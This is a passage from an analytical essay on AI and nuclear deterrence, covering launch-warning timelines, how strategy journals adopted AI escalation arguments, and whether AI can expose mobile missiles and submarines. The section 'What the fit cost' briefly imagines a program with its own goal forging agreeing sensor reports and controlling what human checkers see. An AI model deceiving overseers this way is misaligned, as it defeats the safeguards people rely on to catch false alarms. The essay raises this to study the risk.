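| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the engines. | Assumption |
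| 4 | NORAD completes its first assessment. | Three minutes, from Johnson |
| 15 | Radar detects the missiles. | Borning's estimate of about half the flight |
| 18 | NORAD confirms the attack. | Assumption that this also takes three minutes |
| 20 | Officers have reached and briefed the president. | The time left over |
| 20 to 23 | The president decides. | Three minutes, from Lewis |
| 23 | The last moment for a launch order passes. | Seven minutes before impact, from the National Security Archive |
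| 30 | The warheads arrive. | Flight time, from Lewis |

On this timeline, Lewis's estimate fits a president who hears of the attack only after radar has confirmed it. Blair's ten minutes would fit a president who begins to deliberate at minute 13, on satellite evidence alone. The estimates may therefore differ mainly in when the president's decision time begins.

### More time or less

AI could speed up the assessment of an attack warning, though it cannot extend radar coverage past the horizon or slow the warheads down. If software cut the three-minute assessment after radar detection to thirty seconds, the time for briefing and decision would rise from five minutes to seven and a half. Horowitz and colleagues note that quicker launch procedures also give a president longer to think, because the order can come later, but that they leave fewer chances to stop a mistake. Johnson thought strategists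 had overlooked the possibility that AI might give commanders more time.

Trusting the software's reading of the satellite data, without waiting for radar, would save much more time. The president could then hear a confirmed warning at minute 4 and have 19 minutes before the deadline. But the president would be relying on weaker evidence, because the warning would not have been independently checked. Borning made the same objection to Garwin's 1979 plan.

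Faster analysis can also create a hurried decision where there was none. Suppose a submarine fires missiles that will land in ten minutes. The deadline for a launch order is then minute 3, but NORAD does not complete its first assessment until minute 4, so the president cannot launch the land-based missiles in time and has to wait. If AI shortens the assessment to thirty seconds, the warning arrives at minute 1.5, and the president has ninety seconds to decide whether to launch.

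Governments might not use the saved time to deliberate. The American rules that Hayes analyses allow the balance between catching launches and avoiding false reports to vary. They require almost error-free warnings of attacks on the United States, but accept more false reports of short-range missiles in a regional war in exchange for speed. Operators of the regional system must take two separate actions to release a warning in peacetime, but in a crisis a site commander may reduce this to one. None of this involves AI, but it shows an organisation letting commanders drop a safeguard when a false report could do the most harm. The regional and national systems also share satellites, so faulty data could reach both.

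The time pressure is partly a matter of policy. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of how to give the president more time to decide, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) carried out for the Pentagon in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. They recommended earlier warning and better preparation of advisers, and also saw a use for better tools to present information. They rejected giving up the option to launch quickly, because they thought that option helped to deter attack. But they denied that a launch was the expected response to a warning. The president can always wait, and they found that officers had recognised every past false alarm before it required a presidential decision. They worried more that a president would misread an enemy's intentions during a real war.

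Chambers and colleagues thought that a president would feel strong pressure to launch within minutes only if a massive attack seemed likely to disarm the United States. They considered such an attack extremely unlikely because Russia could not destroy the American submarines at sea. A president who trusts the submarines to survive can let the deadline at minute 23 pass, find out whether the warheads are real, and still retaliate. If a rival's AI ever made the submarines easy to find, no amount of faster warning would make up for losing that option.

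## Why journals accepted the argument

Nuclear escalation was not the first danger from AI that editors took up, unless "danger" is defined narrowly. They plausibly took it up because it fitted the deterrence theory they already knew, but this is hard to prove. No editor of the five journals appears to have explained such a decision in public, and nobody has published figures on the AI manuscripts that the journals turned down.

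### The earliest articles

The earliest rival candidate is "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", which the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published in 2016, a year before Altmann and Sauer's article. Kareem Ayoub, a medical and doctoral student at Oxford, wrote it with Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London. They argued that AI would soon change how states make strategy and disrupt existing balances of power. They dealt mostly with narrow AI, programs built for one kind of task, and then looked further ahead to general AI. Their first footnote cites press reports of warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI could threaten humanity. *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's introduction to a 2024 forum in *International Studies Review*, cites the article for a more hopeful idea, that governments using AI for high-level decisions might avoid some common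 human biases.

The other candidate, Payne's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), appeared in *Survival* too late to be first. Payne compared AI with nuclear weapons and thought AI might prove more revolutionary, because nuclear weapons had left strategy to human minds. He discussed nuclear danger in several places, suggesting, for instance, that groups of underwater robots at narrow points in the ocean could find submarines by sensing tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. But he gave more space to who would gain power. He expected the second-best military algorithm to lose badly to the best, whereas a crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can deter a much stronger enemy.

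Horowitz also wrote about the balance of power before he wrote about escalation. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which changed armies but are not weapons.

The table below lists early articles from the five journals. Where nothing is known about how referees treated an article, the last column gives the journal's usual practice.

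| Date | Article | Journal | Main claim | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ayoub and Payne | *Journal of Strategic Studies* | AI will change strategy and upset balances of power | Anonymous referees |
| Spring 2017 | Lieber and Press | *International Security* | Accuracy and sensors expose nuclear forces | Anonymous referees |
| October 2017 | Altmann and Sauer | *Survival* | Autonomous weapons will cause an arms race and unintended escalation | Anonymous reviewers, whom the authors thank |
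| 2018 | Leys | *Strategic Studies Quarterly* | Autonomous weapons could change the course of crises | Peer-reviewed journal |
| May 2018 | *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* | *Texas National Security Review* | AI could shift military power | Anonymous referees for research articles |
| October 2018 | Payne | *Survival* | AI could transform strategy more deeply than nuclear weapons did | Unknown, as the journal mixes articles and commentary |
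| September 2019 | Horowitz, *When Speed Kills* | *Journal of Strategic Studies* | Speed and uncertainty could make autonomous weapons destabilising | Anonymous referees, in a guest-edited issue |
| 2020 | Johnson | *Journal of Strategic Studies* | AI advice could weaken human control of nuclear weapons | Anonymous referees |

Three of the eight articles, including the earliest, are about the balance of power. Four are about escalation or stability, but only Johnson's is mainly about AI in nuclear command. Lieber and Press's article is about nuclear weapons but hardly about AI. If a loss of power counts as a danger, nuclear escalation was not the first AI danger that these journals accepted. Even if "danger" means only a route to a war that nobody chose, the first article was Altmann and Sauer's, which is mostly about conventional drones.

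*International Security* seems to have been later than the other journals to publish an article mainly about AI. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay published one there in the winter of 2021–22, but it had little to do with nuclear escalation. *Security Politics and Artificial Intelligence*, Bahcecik's review of recent research, describes it as an economic model of how data and judgement matter in war.

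### Older debates in other journals

Scholars in neighbouring fields had been publishing on the dangers of autonomous weapons for about a decade. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer described a "rapidly expanding" literature on the technical, legal and ethical questions. They cited Robert Sparrow, who had written about killer robots in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007, and Noel Sharkey, who had asked in a defence periodical in 2008 whether a robot could tell soldiers from civilians. By 2012 the *International Review of the Red Cross* had published Peter Asaro's case for a ban.

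The stability argument was not new either. Altmann and Sauer wrote that it had generally been neglected, but they listed seven earlier works as exceptions, none of which had appeared in the five journals. The list began with a 2004 article by Altmann and Mark Gubrud in an engineers' magazine. The others were books, a book chapter, a talk to diplomats in Geneva, and pieces in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the computing monthly that had published Borning's warning in 1987.

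Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a 2024 review for the *RUSI Journal*, found that research on AI in international relations went back further than many people assumed. She dated its start to around the turn of the century, when it focused narrowly on war and security, especially autonomous weapons, and said it grew rapidly after 2020. She sorted it into four themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Nuclear escalation is not one of them. She put Altmann and Sauer, Horowitz and Johnson under the balance of power, as scholars asking how competition over AI would affect strategic stability. Baele and Bukhari trace the first such research to the early 1990s and say it took a broader view than the later work on warfare. They too treat the nuclear danger as one topic among several.

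Authors presented the strategic side of the subject as a gap in the research, although philosophers and lawyers had long accepted that autonomous weapons could be dangerous. Payne called the strategic studies literature on AI "sparse", and Leys complained that scholars had largely failed to explore how autonomous weapons might affect strategy. Outside the journals, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* in The National Interest made the same complaint, saying that moral and legal views dominated the debate, and asked how the weapons would affect arms races, crises and escalation.

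### What the authors borrowed

The footnotes show the fit with older theory. Altmann and Sauer took their definitions of stability from a 1985 congressional report, and they cited Sagan and Blair on false alarms and Perrow on "normal accidents". For the threat to submarines, they relied on a 2016 report from British Pugwash, a scientists' group that works on arms control.

Payne drew on Thomas Schelling and on the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis argued that nuclear weapons had transformed world politics, a view scholars call the theory of the nuclear revolution. Once both sides can retaliate after any attack, he argued, even the loser of a small war can destroy the winner, so both have to avoid serious provocations. Horowitz's 2026 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still started from Schelling and Wohlstetter.

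| Claim about AI | Made by | Older concept | Authority cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| States will race to build autonomous weapons | Altmann and Sauer | Arms-race stability | Office of Technology Assessment, 1985 |
| Swarms could start a fight by mistake | Altmann and Sauer | Crisis stability and accidental war | The same report, Sagan, Blair and Perrow |
| Underwater drones could find missile submarines | Altmann and Sauer | Second-strike capability | British Pugwash, 2016 |
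| AI could change strategy more than nuclear weapons did | Payne | The nuclear revolution | Jervis and Schelling |
| AI could create pressure to strike first | Horowitz, 2026 | Strategic stability | Schelling and Wohlstetter |
| Machines could take over part of the launch decision | Horowitz, 2026 | Nuclear command and control | Blair's 1993 book on accidental nuclear war |

Bode describes this as the general habit of strategic studies scholars, who add AI to their analysis but keep their established concepts. She finds that they see no urgent need for new ones.

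The pairings show that the argument fitted established theory, but not that editors accepted it for that reason, because nearly every article in these journals does the same, whatever its subject. Suppose that scholars submitted 20 manuscripts that tied AI to deterrence theory and two that did not, and that each had a one-in-four chance of acceptance. About five of the first kind would appear in print, and the chance that neither of the other two would appear is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 per cent. The published record could therefore easily suggest a preference that editors did not have, and only the rejected manuscripts could show whether they had one.

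A little evidence survives of how reviewers and editors handled the argument. Altmann and Sauer thank anonymous reviewers in three notes, including one for the idea of an agreement among the major powers to keep swarms apart or to put nuclear weapons off limits to them. At least one referee, then, saw the article as a problem in arms control and helped to push it that way. The guest editors of the 2019 special issue wrote that emerging technologies had received little systematic study. They wanted to apply existing scholarship and historical data to the alarm about these technologies, so they intended a good connection to older theory. They were also sceptical of the alarm, so their issue is poor evidence that editors wanted to spread it.

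Authors seem to have needed to engage with existing theory but not to agree with it. The most revealing account is in the acknowledgements of *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, a book by Lieber and Press that includes a chapter based on the technical argument in their 2017 article. They had framed the manuscript far more narrowly until colleagues spent a day criticising it at the University of Chicago and persuaded them that it was really an attack on the theory of the nuclear revolution, which they call arguably the dominant model in the field. Payne likewise challenged earlier thinking, and got into *Survival* by arguing that AI might break with the human psychology on which all earlier strategy depended.

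### The Pentagon, reputations and money

The argument's fit with deterrence theory also does not explain the timing. That theory was largely complete by 1960. Borning linked computer error to nuclear war in 1987, and Altmann had been writing about robots and stability since 2004, but the five journals took up AI only from about 2016.

The Pentagon's interest better explains the timing. In November 2014 the defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced what became known as the "third offset", a plan to make up for rivals' growing strength with new technology. Officials soon said that AI and robotics were central to it. Altmann and Sauer cite Hagel's speech, Leys begins his abstract with the plan, and Payne opens by comparing it with the role that nuclear weapons had played against the Soviet Union. Three serving officers, one of them the captain of a submarine, also published *The Machine Beneath*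 (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) in *PRISM*, a journal of the Pentagon's National Defense University. The article opens with a scenario in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific on 17 May 2024.

Rapid progress in machine learning at the same time probably mattered as well. Payne pointed to programs that had recently beaten people at poker and Go. Neither development explains why authors wrote about escalation in particular, since an interest in military AI could just as well have produced articles about cost, recruitment or battlefield performance. Most likely, the Pentagon and the new technology made the subject timely, and deterrence theory gave authors a ready way to write about it.

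Some writers' reputations in nuclear strategy may have helped. Lieber and Press had been publishing on nuclear counterforce for a decade, and Sauer had written a book on why the United States had not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Of the three editors of the 2019 issue, Sechser had co-written a book on nuclear coercion and Talmadge had published on the risk of nuclear escalation with China. People who know nuclear strategy also tend to ask nuclear questions about a new technology, whatever editors want. But Leys was a law student when *Strategic Studies Quarterly* published him, and Ayoub's research was mainly medical, so writers did not need a reputation in the nuclear field to be published.

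There is little evidence on whether funding helped the argument gain acceptance. Lieber and Press thank the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Smith Richardson Foundation and a project on countering weapons of mass destruction. These sponsors funded research on nuclear weapons that barely featured AI. Sechser and Talmadge had both held Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowships. Such grants support nuclear specialists and so affect who is available to write about AI, but nothing suggests that a funder asked for the argument. Funders also supported other approaches. The European Union, for example, financed the project on autonomous weapons and international norms that produced Bode's review.

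### Reports before articles

Much of the argument had appeared elsewhere before journals accepted it. Johnson's article, for instance, came after the RAND report, SIPRI's first volume and the preprint by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green. Davis (2019) based an October article in *PRISM* on a February report from two research groups, one of them at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

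The opening footnote of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives a rough indication of where work on the subject was published. Horowitz lists twelve works on AI and strategic stability. Seven are reports from research institutes and commissions, three are journal articles, one is a book and one is a preprint. The oldest is the RAND report.

The order of publication varied with the subject. Lieber and Press made their case about sensors mainly in journals. Horowitz's article on autonomous weapons came out three months before the preprint. The work on nuclear warning and command relied most on reports, perhaps because institutes could bring officials and engineers together in workshops, as RAND did. RAND and SIPRI had made the subject of Johnson's manuscript respectable by the time a referee saw it. That could have influenced the journal's decision as much as any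 link to Schelling.

It also affects how far readers can rely on the articles. Anonymous referees can check whether an author reasons well from the opinions participants gave at a RAND workshop, but they cannot turn those opinions into findings. Publication in a journal does not guarantee that an article was refereed. *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* (Burton 2024) appeared in the same issue of the *RUSI Journal* as Bode's review, and the repository of Burton's university lists it as not refereed.

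### What the fit cost

Deterrence theory is about governments that threaten each other, so most of the early articles treated AI as something that governments own and use. It might fail, an enemy might deceive it, or an officer might trust it too much, but it had no aims of its own. Bode finds two views of technology in strategic studies, one that it is a neutral tool and the other that it develops by its own logic and states can only adapt. Neither view leaves much room for an AI system that works against the people who deployed it.

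The omission affects the safeguards that the articles recommend. Suppose each of two independent sensors raises a false alarm on one day in 100. Both will do so on the same day about once in 10,000 days, which is why warning officers want two kinds of sensor. Now suppose one program prepares both reports and has a goal of its own that is served if people believe the alarm. It can make the reports agree at any time, so the second sensor gives no protection. A human check has the same problem if the program also chooses what the human sees. Research on automation bias assumes that the machine's mistakes are unintentional.

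Some authors went further. Payne described the problem as one of principals and agents, economists' terms for people who give instructions and those who carry them out. An AI might misread a badly specified goal, or might develop "subordinate motivations" while pursuing it. He also mentioned a general AI with goals incompatible with ours, but called the prospect distant and did not discuss it further. *Survival* published this in 2018, so at least one strategic studies journal was willing to print work that raised the subject.

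Payne recalled that Cold War strategists had worried about subordinates who controlled nuclear weapons and might not share their leaders' intentions. A disobedient machine would be a new case of that problem, so deterrence theory did not rule it out either. More recent writers have applied deterrence to AI far more capable than a tool for sorting satellite images. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, adapts mutual assured destruction to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. In their proposal, the players are still states, which deter each other from seizing a decisive lead by being able to sabotage each other's AI projects.

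The narrow focus therefore came mostly from scholars' choices about which AI to discuss. Bahcecik found that security scholars often limited themselves to existing, narrow applications, and that those with a more favourable view of military AI were especially quick to separate narrow from general AI. Sometimes they used the distinction to label critics "alarmists" and present their own approach as saner. Scholars who hoped to persuade officers and officials had a reason to keep to narrow AI, which was the more respectable subject.

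The fit also let authors write at length without much evidence about AI. In the forum that Baele and Bukhari introduced, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen warned that scholars were repeating a mistake from early work on cyber conflict, which had reasoned from the supposed nature of the technology instead of from cases. They thought institutions and social habits would matter more than the technology. Deterrence theory makes the mistake easy, since a scholar can work out how a perfect program for finding missile launchers would change a first-strike calculation without asking whether an air force could build or maintain one.

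The narrower choice has a good defence. Armed forces in 2018 were buying narrow systems, and Payne saw no credible or imminent prospect of a malign machine. An argument that depends only on faulty software and frightened leaders can also persuade people who doubt that machines will ever have goals. If that argument is right, governments have reason to act whatever happens with general AI. Burton asks why scholars should discard a concept as useful as the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another into arming. Hatz adds that a nuclear comparison can be useful where the technologies differ, because it gives people exact terms to describe the difference.

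In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that it is clearer to discuss specific uses of AI, because people tend to call something AI only until it works and then call it software. He excludes artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own algorithms to solve new problems. That boundary was reasonable in 2018, but by the time his essay appeared in the spring of 2026, commercial language models were already doing much of what he excluded, taking loose instructions and writing their own programs to carry them out.

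## Can AI find the hidden forces? The record from 2018 to 2026

Armed forces keep their best sensors secret, but anyone can work out how far a truck can drive in half an hour or how often a satellite passes overhead. Outsiders can therefore check part of the claim that better sensors and software will expose hidden nuclear forces. Most technical work since 2018 has found these forces safer than many strategists feared.

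Some forecasts were bold. Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles. He expected more dangerous crises and excessive arms races unless governments took a broader view of the problem. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), the former American arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller argued that retaliatory forces were becoming vulnerable because sensors were spreading everywhere and software could search their data for moving missiles and submarines.

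### From sighting to strike

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete five steps, and the launcher survives if any of them fails. A sensor detects an object, and an analyst or a program identifies it as a launcher. Sensors then track it as it moves, and someone passes its position to a commander and on to a weapon. Finally, the weapon has to arrive before the launcher has moved too far.

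A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,257 square kilometres. If the launcher has to stay on a single road, the attacker needs to cover only 40 kilometres of road, 20 in each direction.

Glaser and Fetter's estimate of the area the American missile force could cover works out to roughly 17 to 40 square kilometres per warhead. At that rate, destroying one launcher would take about 31 to 75 warheads in open country and six to nine along a single road. In the *Journal of Strategic Studies* article *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) give similar figures of at least several dozen warheads off the road and up to a dozen on it.

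AI can mainly shorten the time between sighting the target and launching the weapon. The area the target could have reached grows with the square of the total delay, so the benefit depends heavily on how long the weapon takes to arrive. The table assumes open country, a target moving at 40 kilometres an hour, and either 30 minutes or one minute for analysis and orders.

| Flight time of the weapon | Area if analysis and orders take 30 minutes | Area if they take 1 minute |
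|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5,027 sq km | 1,342 sq km |
| 10 minutes | 2,234 sq km | 169 sq km |
| 3 minutes | 1,521 sq km | 22 sq km |

The faster software cuts the area by about three-quarters when the flight takes half an hour, which still leaves far more ground than a few warheads could cover. It cuts the area by almost 99 per cent when the flight takes three minutes. This supports Geist and Lohn's proposal to keep short-range weapons away from a rival's launchers, because those are the weapons AI would make much more dangerous.

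Better tracking during the flight would not help existing American missiles either. Fetter and Sankaran note that the warheads cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch.

Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on a rocket, then glide through the upper atmosphere. They can change course, but they are not much faster than ordinary ballistic warheads. Over 6,000 kilometres, a glider takes about 19 minutes and an ordinary ballistic warhead about 25. A ballistic missile on a low path arrives sooner than either.

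Gliders have more effect on warning time, because they fly so low that ground radar detects them late. Fetter and Sankaran analysed a Russian attack on the missile base at Minot, North Dakota, choosing the route most favourable to American radar. After radar confirmed the attack, the president would have two minutes to decide instead of 14. They were not very worried, because Russia would need hundreds of gliders to threaten America's 400 silos. The United States could also accept confirmation from a second type of satellite that tracks the glider's heat.

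### Watching launchers from space

Cameras alone cannot track launchers, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which on average coincide for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellite cameras could have seen all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud. One mode produces detailed images of a small area, and another scans for movement. A launcher disappears from the movement scan when it parks, and the detailed mode is little use unless the operator knows roughly where to look.

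In the 2000s the Pentagon wanted a constellation of radar satellites, and in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office compared several designs. The most capable had 21 satellites and would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each additional one.

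Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 that cost $5 million to $10 million each, but each searches only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 satellites would have searched. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so on these figures the price of searching a given area has fallen by half at most. Many small satellites do, however, leave shorter gaps between passes.

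In his MIT doctoral thesis in nuclear engineering, *Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald modelled the whole problem of tracking launchers by radar. He designed satellite constellations and used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random variations, to estimate how well they would detect launchers. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position and how the attacker would spread its warheads over the possible area. He did this for one opponent with nuclear forces comparable to the attacker's and for another with weaker forces.

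Tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald still thought such systems were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles, because countermeasures were cheap or already available.

The simplest countermeasure is for a launcher to move when no satellite is overhead. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so the crew can know in advance when it is safe to drive. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), a plan for research on the same problem, explains why even short gaps matter. A launcher that moves for 20 minutes at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in about 560 square kilometres. If it hides when the satellites return and moves again during five more gaps of the same length, the area grows to about 20,000 square kilometres. An attacker would have to keep this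 area from growing for every launcher at once, over days or weeks.

In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argued that other scholars had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their missiles badly. An earlier Chinese study, Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), also questioned whether the proposed American radar satellites could follow China's launchers persistently. But Li did not think the launchers were sure to survive, because the United States had so many warheads to fire at them.

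### Telling a launcher from a truck

AI should help most with identification, because analysts cannot keep up with the data. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a program has plenty of pictures to learn from.

But a program also has to reject a great many other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a program that mistook only 0.01 per cent of them for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. If a second sensor had the same error rate but made its mistakes independently, only about one false target would remain for every 100 launchers. However, the sensors will often fail together when an enemy is trying to deceive them. Both may mistake a good decoy for a launcher or miss a launcher that is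 well disguised. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary semi-truck.

Programs can also greatly overestimate their own accuracy. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on sensor data to detect a single missile viewed at a slant, then tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent. The result became public in 2021, and image recognition has improved greatly since, so a newer program might well pass the same test.

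Deliberate deception is a more lasting problem. Small changes to an image that mislead one neural network often mislead others built by different people, so an enemy can prepare a deception without seeing the target program. In 2020 researchers broke 13 proposed defences against such changes, though nobody had found a single attack that worked against every defence.

Fetter and Sankaran also cited a 2020 study's conclusion that further progress in deep learning was economically unsustainable, and that part of their case has aged badly. But better software still cannot learn from disguises absent from its training data, and a government may save its best disguises for wartime.

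### Finding submarines

A missile submarine is much harder to find than a launcher, but once an attacker has found it, it may be easier to hit. At five knots, a quiet speed, it travels less than five kilometres in half an hour. It could then be anywhere within an area of about 67 square kilometres, compared with 1,257 for the launcher.

American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still have Russia within range of their missiles. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected submarine only from a few hundred metres away. Quantum sensors, which use the sensitivity of individual atoms or tiny circuits, might extend this to several kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran assumed a reliable sensor with a range of five kilometres. Each would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area would take nearly four million of them.

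Searching the area once a day would take about 10,000 flying drones, comparable to the number of commercial aircraft in flight at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, comparable to the number of ships at sea. Even then, a submarine moving at five knots could travel more than 200 kilometres between searches.

Underwater drones also lack power. A submarine's reactor lets it stay out for months, and Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered drone could keep up with it. Seawater also blocks radio and radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far. So a drone that finds a submarine might have to surface or make a noise to report it, which could warn the crew.

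An attacker needs far fewer sensors at a chokepoint. A line of 25 sensors, each with a five-kilometre range, could cover a strait 250 kilometres wide. Payne's 2018 suggestion that robots could wait for submarines at chokepoints is therefore physically plausible, if the sensors work outside the laboratory. But American submarines, unlike early Soviet ones, can reach the open ocean without passing through a chokepoint.

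Russian and Chinese submarines now generally stay closer to home, where their own navies can protect them. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that better sensors, drones and underwater communication can help protect missile submarines as well as threaten them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

AI's direct contribution looks modest so far. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, published in *International Security*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found a real improvement only where AI helps passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, pick a submarine out of background noise. He considered the improvement incremental and saw no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are secure today. Horowitz reports in *Artificial Intelligence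 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the US Navy's Task Force Ocean sought to collect ocean data and train programs to track better than people do.

Others expect much more from satellites. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes using space radar to look for the wakes submarines leave on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran write that a fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves, so the method would probably miss one on a quiet patrol.

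Pimpale also suggests lasers, which might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres. Clouds would block the lasers and leave gaps in coverage, and underwater drones would still have to follow any submarine the satellites found.

*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), another pessimistic study, says in its subtitle that the task of evading detection "may be insuperable". But its forecast is for the 2050s, so nothing that has happened by 2026 can refute it.

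### AI for hiding

Edward Geist, who had co-written RAND's 2018 report, went further than these sceptics in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI would be more useful for hiding nuclear forces than for finding them. General Ronald Fogleman, chief of staff of the US Air Force, had expressed the hope Geist was attacking in 1996. He predicted that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and no public evidence suggests that any country can do this.

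*More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of the book, explains Geist's two main reasons. One is that some data will be false, because a sensor has failed or an enemy has planted it. A program needs a theory of which data to ignore, and more data of equally doubtful quality cannot provide that theory.

The other comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many different situations on the ground could produce the same sensor readings. Adding sensors rules some of them out but gives the program more data to reconcile. The work can grow faster than the available computing power, so an exact answer might arrive long after the launchers have moved.

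This argument is limited because the mathematics concerns the hardest cases. Lin notes that ordinary cases may be manageable, or that an approximate answer may be good enough. An attacker does not need a perfect picture of a battlefield to find a truck. But the defender has some control over how hard the problem is and can try to make it harder.

Geist calls the tools for doing this "fog-of-war machines". They include AI-generated radio signals, forged images and physical objects designed to mislead image recognition. Suppose 100 launchers each travel with 99 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from the real thing. An attacker that hits 1,500 of these 10,000 objects will destroy only about 15 launchers, even if it knows exactly where every object is.

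The defender can also test its decoys against its own launchers and sensors, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. This is Geist's strongest point, because it would hold even if AI improved. It is less certain for a state with poor AI and little territory. Karadeniz, who reviewed the book for the journal *Insight Turkey*, thought Geist wrote too little about regions such as South Asia. Deception could also make a crisis more dangerous, because decoys leaving their bases to protect the real launchers might look to the other side like preparations for an attack.

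### A large lead in AI

Many countermeasures work because they cost much less than the systems they defeat. Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI could change this by the mid-2030s. An attacker now has to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the enemy's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome its own reluctance to kill millions of people. In his view, most of these tasks are physically possible but prohibitively expensive. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by taking over engineering and office work.

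His own figures suggest that this would be difficult. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, and he supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold cut, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the two cost the same.

He also uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration. The other 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing and launching rockets, and that cost would remain even if AI made all the research and administration free. For total costs to fall to a tenth of their current level, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects savings there, because production includes engineering and testing as well as physical work, but his forecast does not rely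 on better robots.

A tenfold cut in cost would bring MacDonald's satellites down from hundreds of billions of dollars to tens of billions, which a superpower could afford. But jammers and decoys, many of which are already cheap, would still work, and a missile's flight would be no shorter.

Pimpale also thinks that accurate, very small nuclear weapons could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands. Fetter and Sankaran reach a similar figure, 10,000 to 40,000, but only for an attack on American missile silos. They expect that a full attack, which would also hit bomber bases and buried command posts, would still kill several million people.

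Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, took a more cautious view in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", a 2025 article in the policy magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They told 80,000 Hours that a state could escape retaliation by destroying all its rival's weapons, by disabling its nuclear command, or by building a missile defence strong enough to stop whatever survived. They think AI could help with each, but probably not enough. A single surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads, and nobody can rehearse an attack on all of a rival's weapons. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported complete certainty about where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

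They were least sure about cyber attacks on nuclear command. Such an attack might need only to delay retaliation while other weapons struck, but the attacker could not test it on the real network without risking discovery. Some states also prepare for the loss of their command. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain orders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Fetter and Sankaran likewise doubt that cyber weapons would tempt a government into a first strike, although one that had already decided to attack might use them.

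Much of the disagreement between Pimpale and these sceptics is about time. A large satellite constellation takes years to build, and in that time a rival can put nets over roads and improve its decoys. A sudden leap in AI might leave a rival no time to respond, and Lalwani accepts that this could change the answer. Pimpale also warns that governments may expand their arsenals or rely more on launch on warning before any of the new systems work. In Horowitz's 2026 theory, too, states that doubt their ability to retaliate are the most likely to take risks with AI.

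### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

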